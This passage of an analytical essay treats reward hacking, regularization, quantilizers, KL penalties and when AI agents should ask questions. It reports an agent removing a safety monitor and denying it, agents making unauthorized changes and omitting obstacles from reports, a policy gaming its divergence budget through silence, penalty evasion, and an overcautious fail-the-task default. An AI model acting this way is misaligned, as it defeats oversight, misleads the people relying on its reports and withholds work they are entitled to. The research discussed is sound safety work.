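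This evidence comes from one family of penalties in small environments built to contain a cheat, and the test compares only three policies. A fourth policy could be a good compromise even where the table shows 0%, and another might score higher than the intended one where it shows 100%. The right $\lambda$ could also differ from run to run. Still, the test shows that poor tuning isn't always the reason a penalty fails to suppress hacking.

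The paper's own method instead uses what the agent has learned about rewards so far. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using this earlier knowledge and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In the four grids and three simulated robot tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. But the agent needed initial data free of hacking, and without any it did no better than ordinary training in the one environment tested. In the tomato task, it also needed a model of the world that the bucket couldn't fool.

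### The slider between safety and capability

Even when a good setting exists, people may not choose it. Some alignment researchers object to any method that works like a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other, because its success depends on everyone keeping the slider close enough to the safe end. A developer can always gain a little by moving it slightly toward capability, and each move may do no visible harm until one goes too far. Developers face the same temptation with a penalty that they relax gradually as the agent learns. These researchers would prefer a theory for finding the setting that achieves the most of what people want, so that moving the slider in either direction makes the result worse. A method in which safety and capability improve together would be better still.

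Gillen replies that a bound on the proxy's error provides such a setting. In the complaints example with $k = 0.01$, lowering $q$ from 10% to 1% reduces the guaranteed value from 1.91 to 1.08, so a developer who trusts the bound has no reason to make that change. He considers this only a slight improvement over choosing $q$ by hand, and accepts that people will be tempted to bypass a limit on what their system can do.

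The reply seems right, but it shifts part of the temptation from the choice of $q$ to the choice of $k$. A developer who wants a more capable agent can assume a smaller error, and under the same formula, an error below 0.0008 makes taking down the form the recommended choice. Other people can at least check an error estimate by sampling plans themselves, which they can't do for a preference for a bolder setting.

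## Cautious defaults and clarifying questions in current AI agents

If we know only that two numbers add up to ten, regularization can pick a pair, but we need another measurement, such as the difference between the numbers, to know whether that pair is right. An AI agent with an unclear task has a similar choice. It can follow a cautious default, which works like a prior, or ask the person, which adds a measurement. A default avoids interrupting the person and delaying the work, but it may be wrong for them, and asking would get the agent closer to what they want.

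### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up this repository". The agent finds leftover build files, which anyone can regenerate, and some old branches with work that never reached the main version. It can guess that the programmer wants both gone and delete them, delete only the build files, or ask about the branches first.

We can measure everything in minutes of people's time. A full cleanup is worth 10 if nobody needs the branches. If somebody does, that person has to spend 200 minutes redoing the deleted work. The minimum is worth 4 either way. A question takes 2, and the agent then does the full cleanup or the minimum, depending on the answer. Let $p$ be the probability that somebody needs the branches.

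| $p$ | Guess | Do the minimum | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | −11.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| 80% | −158.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Each row has a different best choice. To find where the choice changes, let $g$ be the value of a correct full cleanup, $m$ the value of the minimum, $L$ the loss from a wrong deletion and $k$ the cost of a question. Guessing is worth $(1-p)g - pL$ on average, and asking is worth $(1-p)g + pm - k$. Asking therefore beats guessing when $p(m+L) > k$, and it beats the minimum when $(1-p)(g-m) > k$. Together, these give

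$$\frac{k}{m+L} \;<\; p \;<\; 1 - \frac{k}{g-m},$$

which here means between 1% and 67%.

Before we subtract the time it takes, the question is worth the smaller of $p(m+L)$ and $(1-p)(g-m)$. Its value peaks at 5.8 minutes when $p$ is about 2.9%, where guessing and doing the minimum are equally good. When $p$ is 50%, the agent is most uncertain about the branches, but the question is worth only 3 minutes because the agent would leave the branches alone anyway, and half the time the answer would confirm that choice.

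Making an action reversible reduces the need to ask. If the agent backs up the branches first, a wrong deletion might waste 5 minutes instead of 200. Asking is then best only when $p$ is between 22% and 67%. At 10%, the agent should go ahead, which is worth 8.5 minutes on average, ignoring the time spent on the backup.

Combining questions also helps. Suppose a large cleanup involves 40 decisions like this one, each with a $p$ of 0.5%. Asking about one would save about 1 minute on average but take 2 minutes, so an agent that considers them separately never asks. A single list covering all 40 would save about 41 minutes and might take the programmer 5 minutes to read.

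The weak point is the agent's estimate of $p$. If the agent estimates 0.1% when the true value is 10%, it will calculate that asking isn't worthwhile and delete the branches, losing 11 minutes on average.

### The defaults that developers write down

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" at how to behave when nobody has stated a preference, which is close to the definition of a prior. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. The reason, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

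*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the new version's advice on ambiguous questions as covering every reading where possible, and otherwise seeking clarification or offering a safer alternative. The model should also check when it expects that the person might not endorse the request on reflection. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of the spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Most bills don't need a question, but changed details make fraud more likely, and a payment to the wrong account may be hard to recover.

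The document also limits how far a model may rely on inference. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The model may point out consequences that the person overlooked, but it shouldn't treat a prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. This objection would apply even if the prediction were accurate. The calculation above omits the objection because it counts only whether the branches end up in the right state, not who made the choice.

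In another example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new version with the previous one, explains that placing the order and flatly refusing are both violations of the Model Spec. The approved reply asks whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding. The two requests conflict, and any fixed rule for ranking them, such as "the latest one wins", would be wrong for some users.

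In the August 2026 version, the rule on side effects was a *root* rule, which nothing in a conversation can override. It is now a *user-level* rule, which a user can override by saying so explicitly. According to 日本時事新聞, the new text requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already permit. In the repository example, the change presumably lets the programmer decide how much risk to accept, which is reasonable for their own branches but less so for a colleague's.

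At root level, the model must still treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. A model that didn't do this could be careless in a real environment that it mistakes for a simulation.

An older version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more detail on how to combine defaults with questions. In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show a list before unsubscribing from anything, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The list combines many small questions into one, and archiving makes a mistake easy to reverse.

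For small uncertainties, the 2025 version told the model to assume that users have roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person, to avoid asking trivial questions. When a user's goals were unclear, agents were to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Larger jobs needed an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which set out what the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop and ask. In one example, before booking anything for a business trip to London, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit. Every scope also needed a time limit, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new one.

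Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules than the Model Spec does. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. The two documents still largely agree on clarification and caution. Under the constitution, Claude should seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, it should also avoid delays from waiting where it can, for example by making its choices easy to reverse and continuing with other work. The constitution says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. This is consistent with the inequality above, in which a larger $L$ lowers the probability at which asking is better than guessing.

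Microsoft has gone further towards caution, at least in a draft code of conduct. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the 37-page draft, which dates from September 2026 and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under this default, useful work goes undone when a rule is badly written or doesn't fit the case. But if the model reports why it failed, the report can serve as a kind of clarifying question, because the person can respond by correcting the rule or making an exception.

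All of these documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before publishing the new version, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### What agents do when a request is unclear

The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested mostly guessed when the wording was vague, and the office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* made unauthorized changes far more often when requests were ambiguous. These agents may have been bad at asking for clarification, or they may not have noticed the ambiguity.

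Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. They rewrote reports of real software bugs to leave out important details. Agents then tried to fix each bug with the full report, with the shortened one, or with the shortened one and a simulated user who had read the full report and could answer questions. Asking improved performance by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened report alone. But the models struggled to tell complete reports from incomplete ones, so they couldn't reliably identify when to ask. In terms of the repository example, they used the answers well but estimated $p$ badly. These models are now old, but the more recent results on vague wording suggest that newer models still have trouble identifying when to ask.

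A model's guesses about unstated requirements can also fail when the model or the prompt changes. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues studied the instructions that developers write for software built on language models. The models met 41.1% of the requirements that the instructions left out, but underspecified instructions were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. A developer who relies on an unwritten default may get a different one when the model changes, much as a different reference point $x_0$ gives a different answer from the same data. Adding every missing requirement did not reliably help, because the models had trouble following many requirements at once.

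An agent that can't finish a task can still be useful if it explains what stopped it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

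Failing to report an obstacle can do more harm than the obstacle itself. If the agent reports that a file was missing, the person can supply it or change the request; otherwise, they may rely on a result that lacks the file's contents. The models do take fewer improper actions, but a model that stays within its permissions still misleads the person about the work if it doesn't report what it couldn't do. The instructions in Codex helped a lot, which suggests that the models could report obstacles and mainly lacked a strong enough default to do so.

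### Asking about the reward itself

Developers can also ask questions earlier, while they are training an agent. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a proxy reward that a person has written and treat the true reward as the proxy plus a correction $g$:

$$r_{\text{true}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

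Every possible true reward fits this form, so the equation alone assumes nothing. The hope is that the proxy is wrong about only a few kinds of step, and that correcting those takes much less data than learning a whole reward from scratch. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Show a person pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, and ask which run is better.
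3. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

This method collects data on the situations the optimized policy reaches. Fluri and colleagues traced large failures of learned rewards to policies that reach situations the data doesn't cover, and here each round adds those situations to the data. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since it only provides a contrast that helps people spot bad behaviour.

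The answers alone still don't determine the correction. The method assumes that a person prefers run $A$ to run $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $r(A)$ is the total reward of run $A$. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a run in which self-driving cars block a motorway's on-ramps and 6 points to an ordinary run, but the person prefers the ordinary one. For the formula to make that choice 90% likely, the ordinary run must end up 2.2 points ahead, so the correction has to shift the gap by 6.2 points. It could add 6.2 to the ordinary run, subtract 6.2 from the blocked ramps, or divide the change between them. The answer fixes the difference between the two corrections and leaves their sum free, just as $x_1 + x_2 = 10$ fixed the sum and left the difference free.

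The minimum-norm solution would add 3.1 to one run and subtract 3.1 from the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead use two penalties. One penalizes any correction to either run when the proxy already ranks the pair correctly. The other applies when the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, and penalizes only corrections to the run the person preferred. These penalties favour subtracting all 6.2 points from the blocked ramps and leaving the ordinary run alone.

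They justify this by pointing out that most known cases of reward hacking come from proxies that overrate something. If so, raising the reward for ordinary driving would change a number that was already right and could mislead the agent elsewhere. Proxies can also underrate things, so both penalties fade over the rounds, and the person's answers eventually outweigh them. In Tikhonov's method, the penalty should likewise weaken as the data improve.

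In environments built to provoke reward hacking, the method consistently matched or beat the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons to train good policies. The answers to these comparisons were simulated by applying the formula above to a known true reward. Real people answer less consistently, and some kinds of hacking may look fine to them in a recording.

*Active inverse reward design* puts more effort into choosing the questions. It builds on inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward as evidence about the intended one. In each round, the agent presents a few candidate rewards, chosen so that it expects to learn as much as possible from the answer. The person picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment, and the agent uses Bayes' theorem to update its probabilities for the intended reward.

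The question that provides the most information isn't always the most valuable one. In the repository example, the question about the branches provides a full bit of information when $p$ is 50% and only 0.19 bits when $p$ is 2.9%, yet it is worth almost twice as much in the second case. An agent that knows its task should prefer the question most likely to prevent a serious mistake. Maximizing information makes more sense during training, when nobody knows which decisions the agent will face later.

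In simulated grids of 12 by 12 cells, an agent that asked about a single grid came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions but never reached it, because the agent can't learn every difference between rewards from one grid. When the questions covered several grids, about 30 answers were almost enough to reach the best possible performance. As before, a program that knew the true reward supplied the answers. The same limit applied to the household robot, which needed a second household to learn whether the penalty for crossing was above or below 1.

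### The costs of caution

An agent that always does the minimum looks safe because nobody sees the work it could have done. If $p$ is 0.1%, guessing in a thousand cleanups would cause about one wrong deletion, which would lose 200 minutes. Always doing the minimum prevents that loss but gives up more than 96 hours of useful work, net of the 200 minutes saved. If a wrong deletion lost 10,000 minutes instead, guessing would be worth nothing on average, while the minimum would still be worth 4 minutes and asking would be worth 8.

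In the grid experiments, planning cautiously also earned less than planning for the average of the plausible rewards while the agent was still unsure of the true reward. The cautious plans were more predictable, and both kinds of plan became optimal once the agent had found the true reward. Caution therefore reduces the agent's reward most early on, when the agent also has the most to learn from asking.

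The delay caused by a clarifying question can be a bigger problem than the interruption. If an agent working overnight stops to ask a question at 2 a.m., the programmer may not answer until morning, and the agent gets nothing more done that night. Often the agent can avoid this by doing the minimum first and leaving the question for later. In the repository example, the agent removes the leftovers overnight but keeps the branches, so the full cleanup remains possible. This works only if the rest of the job doesn't depend on the answer.

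Frequent questions also make the answers worse. OpenAI warned in its 2025 rules that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. Suppose $p$ is 10% and the programmer approves deletions without looking a fraction $h$ of the time. The value of asking falls from 7.4 to $7.4 - 20.4h$. Once $h$ exceeds one sixth, the agent would do better to leave the branches alone without asking. If the programmer approves half of the requests without looking, asking is worth −2.8, even though the agent has followed the rule about seeking permission every time.

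## Where AI tasks differ from inverse problems

A blurred photograph has one correct sharp version, which doesn't change while someone reconstructs it. But a person who gives an AI agent a task may not have a settled intention, and the agent's work can change the person's mind, the proxy and even the measured penalty. These differences affect every method described so far, though some matter less than they first seem.

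### When there is no settled intention

Clason calls a regularization method convergent only if its error vanishes as the noise level $\delta$ goes to zero, for all data within $\delta$ of the exact data. That requires a fixed answer to converge to. A programmer who asks an AI to delete stale branches may never have considered whether a branch untouched for 29 days is stale. More accurate information about the programmer's wishes can't settle the question if they have no wish about it yet.

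The best reply is that classical methods don't guarantee the true solution either. If all we know is that two numbers add up to ten, these methods converge to the minimum-norm solution, $(5,5)$, even if the true numbers are 9 and 1. The theory needs only a well-defined target, so we could choose one, such as what the programmer would say after looking through a list of branches. This works if the programmer's answer would be the same however the agent presented the list.

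In AI tasks, the agent's default often changes the preference it is supposed to estimate. Suppose someone asks an agent to plan a holiday. If asked now, they would name a budget of 2,000 euros, but they move halfway towards the price of the first plan they see. They settle on 2,500 euros if that plan costs 3,000, and on 1,500 if it costs 1,000. They are content in both cases, and neither figure is a mistaken estimate of the other. An agent scored on final satisfaction could exploit this by first showing whatever plan is easiest to deliver.

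Some guarantees still hold because they don't depend on which intention is the true one. For example, a quantilizer's bound based on the proxy's average error covers every intention the person might settle on, as long as the error limit holds for each. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, similarly suggests that a mild optimizer could work with a distribution over utility functions when the operator's own isn't well defined. But more data won't necessarily bring the agent closer to a right answer, and the bound doesn't stop the agent from steering the person towards one intention over another.

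### Errors that the search finds

Camera noise doesn't depend on which scene the reconstruction algorithm will select. A maximizer, however, picks the plan with the highest proxy score, so it tends to pick plans that the proxy overrates.

Classical theory already allows for errors in the worst possible place, so this difference is less basic than it looks. Clason defines the worst-case error as the largest error over all data within $\delta$ of the exact data, including data an adversary might choose. To show what happens when $\alpha$ shrinks too fast, he constructs errors that point in the directions the method amplifies most. In the two nearly coinciding equations, such an error lies entirely in the difference between the unknowns, where exact inversion makes it 2000 times larger. Regularization works even with these errors, as long as they are no larger than $\delta$.

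AI developers usually have no such $\delta$. They can estimate the proxy's average error on ordinary plans, but the $2\varepsilon$ bound on the loss from maximizing depends on the largest error on any plan. With $N$ equally likely plans, an average error of $k$ limits the largest error to $Nk$. For 10,000 plans and an average error of 0.0011, that limit is 11, the amount by which the proxy overrated the one broken plan in the earlier example.

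The problem is that $N$ can be very large. Clason notes that any two ways of measuring length in a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, but these factors can grow with the dimension until the comparison is useless. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 100 steps has $10^{100}$ possible plans, so a small average error puts practically no limit on the largest error.

Gillen acknowledges that an error bound measured on ordinary situations provides little information about situations absent from the training data. For those, we have to rely on prior beliefs about which new situations resemble the old ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error distribution determines whether over-optimizing a proxy is useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form). Ordinary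 data contain few examples from the tail, so they provide little evidence about which form applies.

### Which failures a penalty addresses

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break the connection between the proxy and the goal. It expands on Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each type with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

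| Type | What goes wrong | Basketball example | Does staying close to ordinary behaviour help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores partly reflect luck | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″ | Hardly |
| Extremal | Extreme scores come from unusual conditions | The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk | Yes |
| Causal | Changing one thing doesn't change the other | Someone takes up basketball to grow taller | Sometimes |
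| Adversarial | Other people respond to the proxy | Players lie about their height | Rarely |

*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends quantilizers and regularization for extremal failures. The other answers in the last column are inferences from how the methods work.

A regressional failure is like the earlier case of independent Gaussian errors, where the plan with the highest score still has the highest expected value, so a penalty would only restrict the agent without improving its choice. To find out the plan's true value, *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests checking it with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first proxy's errors.

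Extremal failures come from either a model that is too simple or a change of regime. As an example of the first, suppose a plan of size $x$ is worth $x - 0.05x^2$, while the proxy is just $x$. For sizes up to 1, the error is at most 0.05, which few people would notice. The true value peaks at 5 when $x = 10$, returns to zero at $x = 20$, and falls to −15 at $x = 30$. An example of the second is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Staying within the tested range avoids both kinds of failure. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation and says the change in behaviour may come with little or no warning, so watching for early signs of trouble is a poor substitute for staying within that range.

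The risk of causal failures depends largely on how the agent raises the proxy. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching anyone. If teachers rarely do this, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will rarely do it either. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the example of windmills, which slow the wind that made their site attractive. Building each windmill may be an ordinary step. A quantilizer can make a plan ten times as common, and its bound on hidden costs assumes that each use of the plan does no more harm when the plan is more common. That assumption seems wrong if windmills fill a valley, even if it is reasonable for a single windmill.

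Adversarial failures are harder still. If an agent buys parts from the highest-rated supplier, as staff always have, suppliers may start paying for fake reviews. The purchases then get worse, but a penalty for departing from the reference behaviour stays at zero because the agent is still choosing suppliers the way staff did.

The categories overlap, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Taking down the complaints form is both an extreme plan and a manipulation of the measure. The quantilizer avoided this plan because staff almost never took the form down. To predict whether a penalty will help, it seems more useful to ask how common the failure is under the reference policy than which category it belongs to.

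### Close to the imitator, far from the people

A regularized answer also depends on how we measure distance. Suppose an agent may differ from the staff who handle complaints by a total variation of 0.1, so it can move 10 percentage points of probability from some plans to others. To maximize its score, it moves all 10 points to taking down the form, and its average value after the hidden cost falls to about −8.0. The 10% quantilizer averages 1.91, even though it is nine times as far from the staff by the same measure.

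Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under a limit on total variation from the reference policy, the only actions that typically become more likely are those optimal for the proxy. KL divergence is safer, because an action impossible under the reference policy stays impossible. The order of a Rényi divergence matters too. A comment on jessicata's *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (2016) points out that a penalty of order zero essentially gives a maximizer, since the agent can satisfy it by keeping a tiny probability on every other action.

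Cohen and colleagues find a different problem with KL divergence. Developers want the agent to behave like people they trust, but they measure its divergence from a model trained to imitate those people. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the agent is close to the people when the agent is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the people.

Suppose the trusted staff never delete audit logs. The imitator's training data can't rule out deletion, so the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Training minimizes the divergence of the staff from the imitator, which is 0.001 nats in this case. An agent that deletes the logs one time in ten has a divergence of 0.37 nats from the imitator, and an agent that always deletes them has a divergence of 6.9 nats. Both agents have an infinite divergence from the staff.

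More data may not solve this. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the data, with more weight for shorter programs. Each explanation of how people behave has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The twin's program needs $\Delta$ extra bits of code to recognize the event and search for the policy, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Data from before the event doesn't change this ratio, because both explanations predict it equally well.

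Once the event happens, an agent can follow the reward-seeking policy with a total KL divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats. If $\Delta$ is 1,000, the limit is 693 nats, which is less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions. This strategy resembles the degenerate explanations of a person's preferences, which also needed only a few extra lines of code and fitted every observation.

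The bound doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

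Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so the researchers tested whether a similar weakness appears in practice. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The open model Mixtral served as the student, the agent's starting point and the reference policy. The reward was how positive another model rated the student's replies. Ordinary KL penalties were hard to tune, so the researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed total divergence for each 256-token conversation.

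With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty turn from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used most of its budget to establish the silence and very little to continue it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change of spacing, and the agent kept up the silence only some of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

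Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real people than from the model imitating them. This is plausible but hard to check, because Mixtral learned from all sorts of text, which may contain more badly formatted transcripts with blank turns than silent teachers. The experiment also didn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are generally simple. It does show that a long run of odd behaviour can add little to the total divergence, which makes the average divergence per token a misleading measure of safety.

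One proposal is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.7 to archiving a log, 0.3 to leaving it alone and 0 to deleting it. Another gives these actions 0.5, 0.498 and 0.002. The lowest values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any agent's KL divergence from the people is then no greater than its KL divergence from the imitator.

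The imitator makes queries less often as it learns, but nobody knows how to build a good approximation to it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, though they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible.

Quantilizers fare better in one respect, because limits on probability ratios carry over from the imitator to people. If an agent is at most 10 times as likely as the imitator to take any given action, and the imitator is at most 5 times as likely as people to take it, then the agent is at most 50 times as likely as people to take it. But ordinary training doesn't limit how much an imitator can overestimate the probability of a rare action, and with the audit logs the ratio is infinite. So the quantilizer's guarantee also needs something like the pessimistic imitator.

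In practice, developers' measures of distance are further from these ideals. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that the exact KL divergence is intractable to compute for language models, so developers estimate it from samples by various methods. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty altogether. Regularization is returning as models use more tools, but it limits drift from the distribution that produced the training samples. That distribution changes as the model learns, so staying near it presumably stabilizes training without keeping the model near people's behaviour.

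### When the agent can act on the penalty

Penalizing an agent's behaviour changes that behaviour, though not always in the intended way, whereas penalizing rough edges in an unknown image doesn't change the image. If the penalty is 0.1 per changed file, an agent could edit 50 files for a penalty of 5, or put all the same edits into one file for a penalty of 0.1. The second option reduces the measured penalty by 98% without reducing the real effect of the edits.

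Image reconstruction has a version of this problem too. Penalizing total variation can produce flat patches that aren't in the true image, because the optimization also searches for solutions with a low penalty, even though no agent is involved. So loopholes are not new, and a better penalty can close some of them in both image reconstruction and AI tasks.

The remaining difference is how the penalty is calculated. A computer calculates an image's total variation from the image itself, and no choice of image can interfere with the calculation. Training software likewise calculates a KL penalty from the probabilities the model assigns to its actions, so the model can't falsify it just by acting on the world. But if the penalty comes from sensors, logs or an overseer's judgement, the agent may be able to influence the measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this metric manipulation,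 applied to the penalty instead of the goal.

This suggests computing penalties where the agent can't reach them, although such penalties often measure less of what people care about. The KL penalty, for example, is hard to fake but doesn't measure harm. Even a carefully computed penalty may not constrain a model that behaves differently in training. Gillen warns that a model trained to optimize mildly could pretend to be optimizing less strongly than it is.

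### Does the comparison explain too much?

A commenter on Gillen's post pointed out that almost any regularizer is the best choice for some worst-case problem, just as almost any decision is the best choice under some prior. If almost any method can be justified this way, calling a method regularization doesn't explain why it works when another fails.

Mathematical results support the commenter. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that a broad class of regularized objectives can be rewritten as problems in which an adversary alters the reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) likewise describes regularization as a game against an imagined opponent.

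The best defence of the comparison is to state what the opponent can do and check whether it covers the errors we are worried about. For the KL penalty, the opponent may lower the reward of each plan $a$ by an amount $g(a)$, or raise it if $g(a)$ is negative, as long as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{g(a)/\beta}\right] \le 1.$$

It can lower a policy's average reward by a maximum of exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$, so it can lower the reward of a plan with reference probability $p$ by at most $\beta \ln(1/p)$.

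Apply this to the complaints form, which staff take down with probability 0.0001. At $\beta = 1$, the opponent can lower that plan's reward by at most 9.2, but the hidden harm is 100. The penalty therefore protects against a much smaller error than the real one, which helps explain why the policy took down the form 41% of the time. Protecting against an error of 100 requires a $\beta$ of at least 10.9. At that value, the agent fixes the underlying fault about 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the staff, so it barely improves on them.

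The quantilizer guards against any hidden cost with a given average over ordinary plans. In this example the average is 0.01, so the guarantee covers the real error, and the company could in principle have learned this by checking enough plans. A chi-squared penalty assumes a correlation, which developers can also estimate. These assumptions could turn out to be false, so the comparison rules some things out.

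Checking a worst case still requires information that many systems don't provide. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that an ordinary reward model, which outputs a single score, has no principled measure of its uncertainty. For some methods, nobody may have stated a suitable worst case. For example, the mathematical argument for penalizing steep gradients assumed continuous actions and doesn't strictly apply to text. The experiments are then the only evidence that the method works on language models, and describing it as regularization provides no further evidence.
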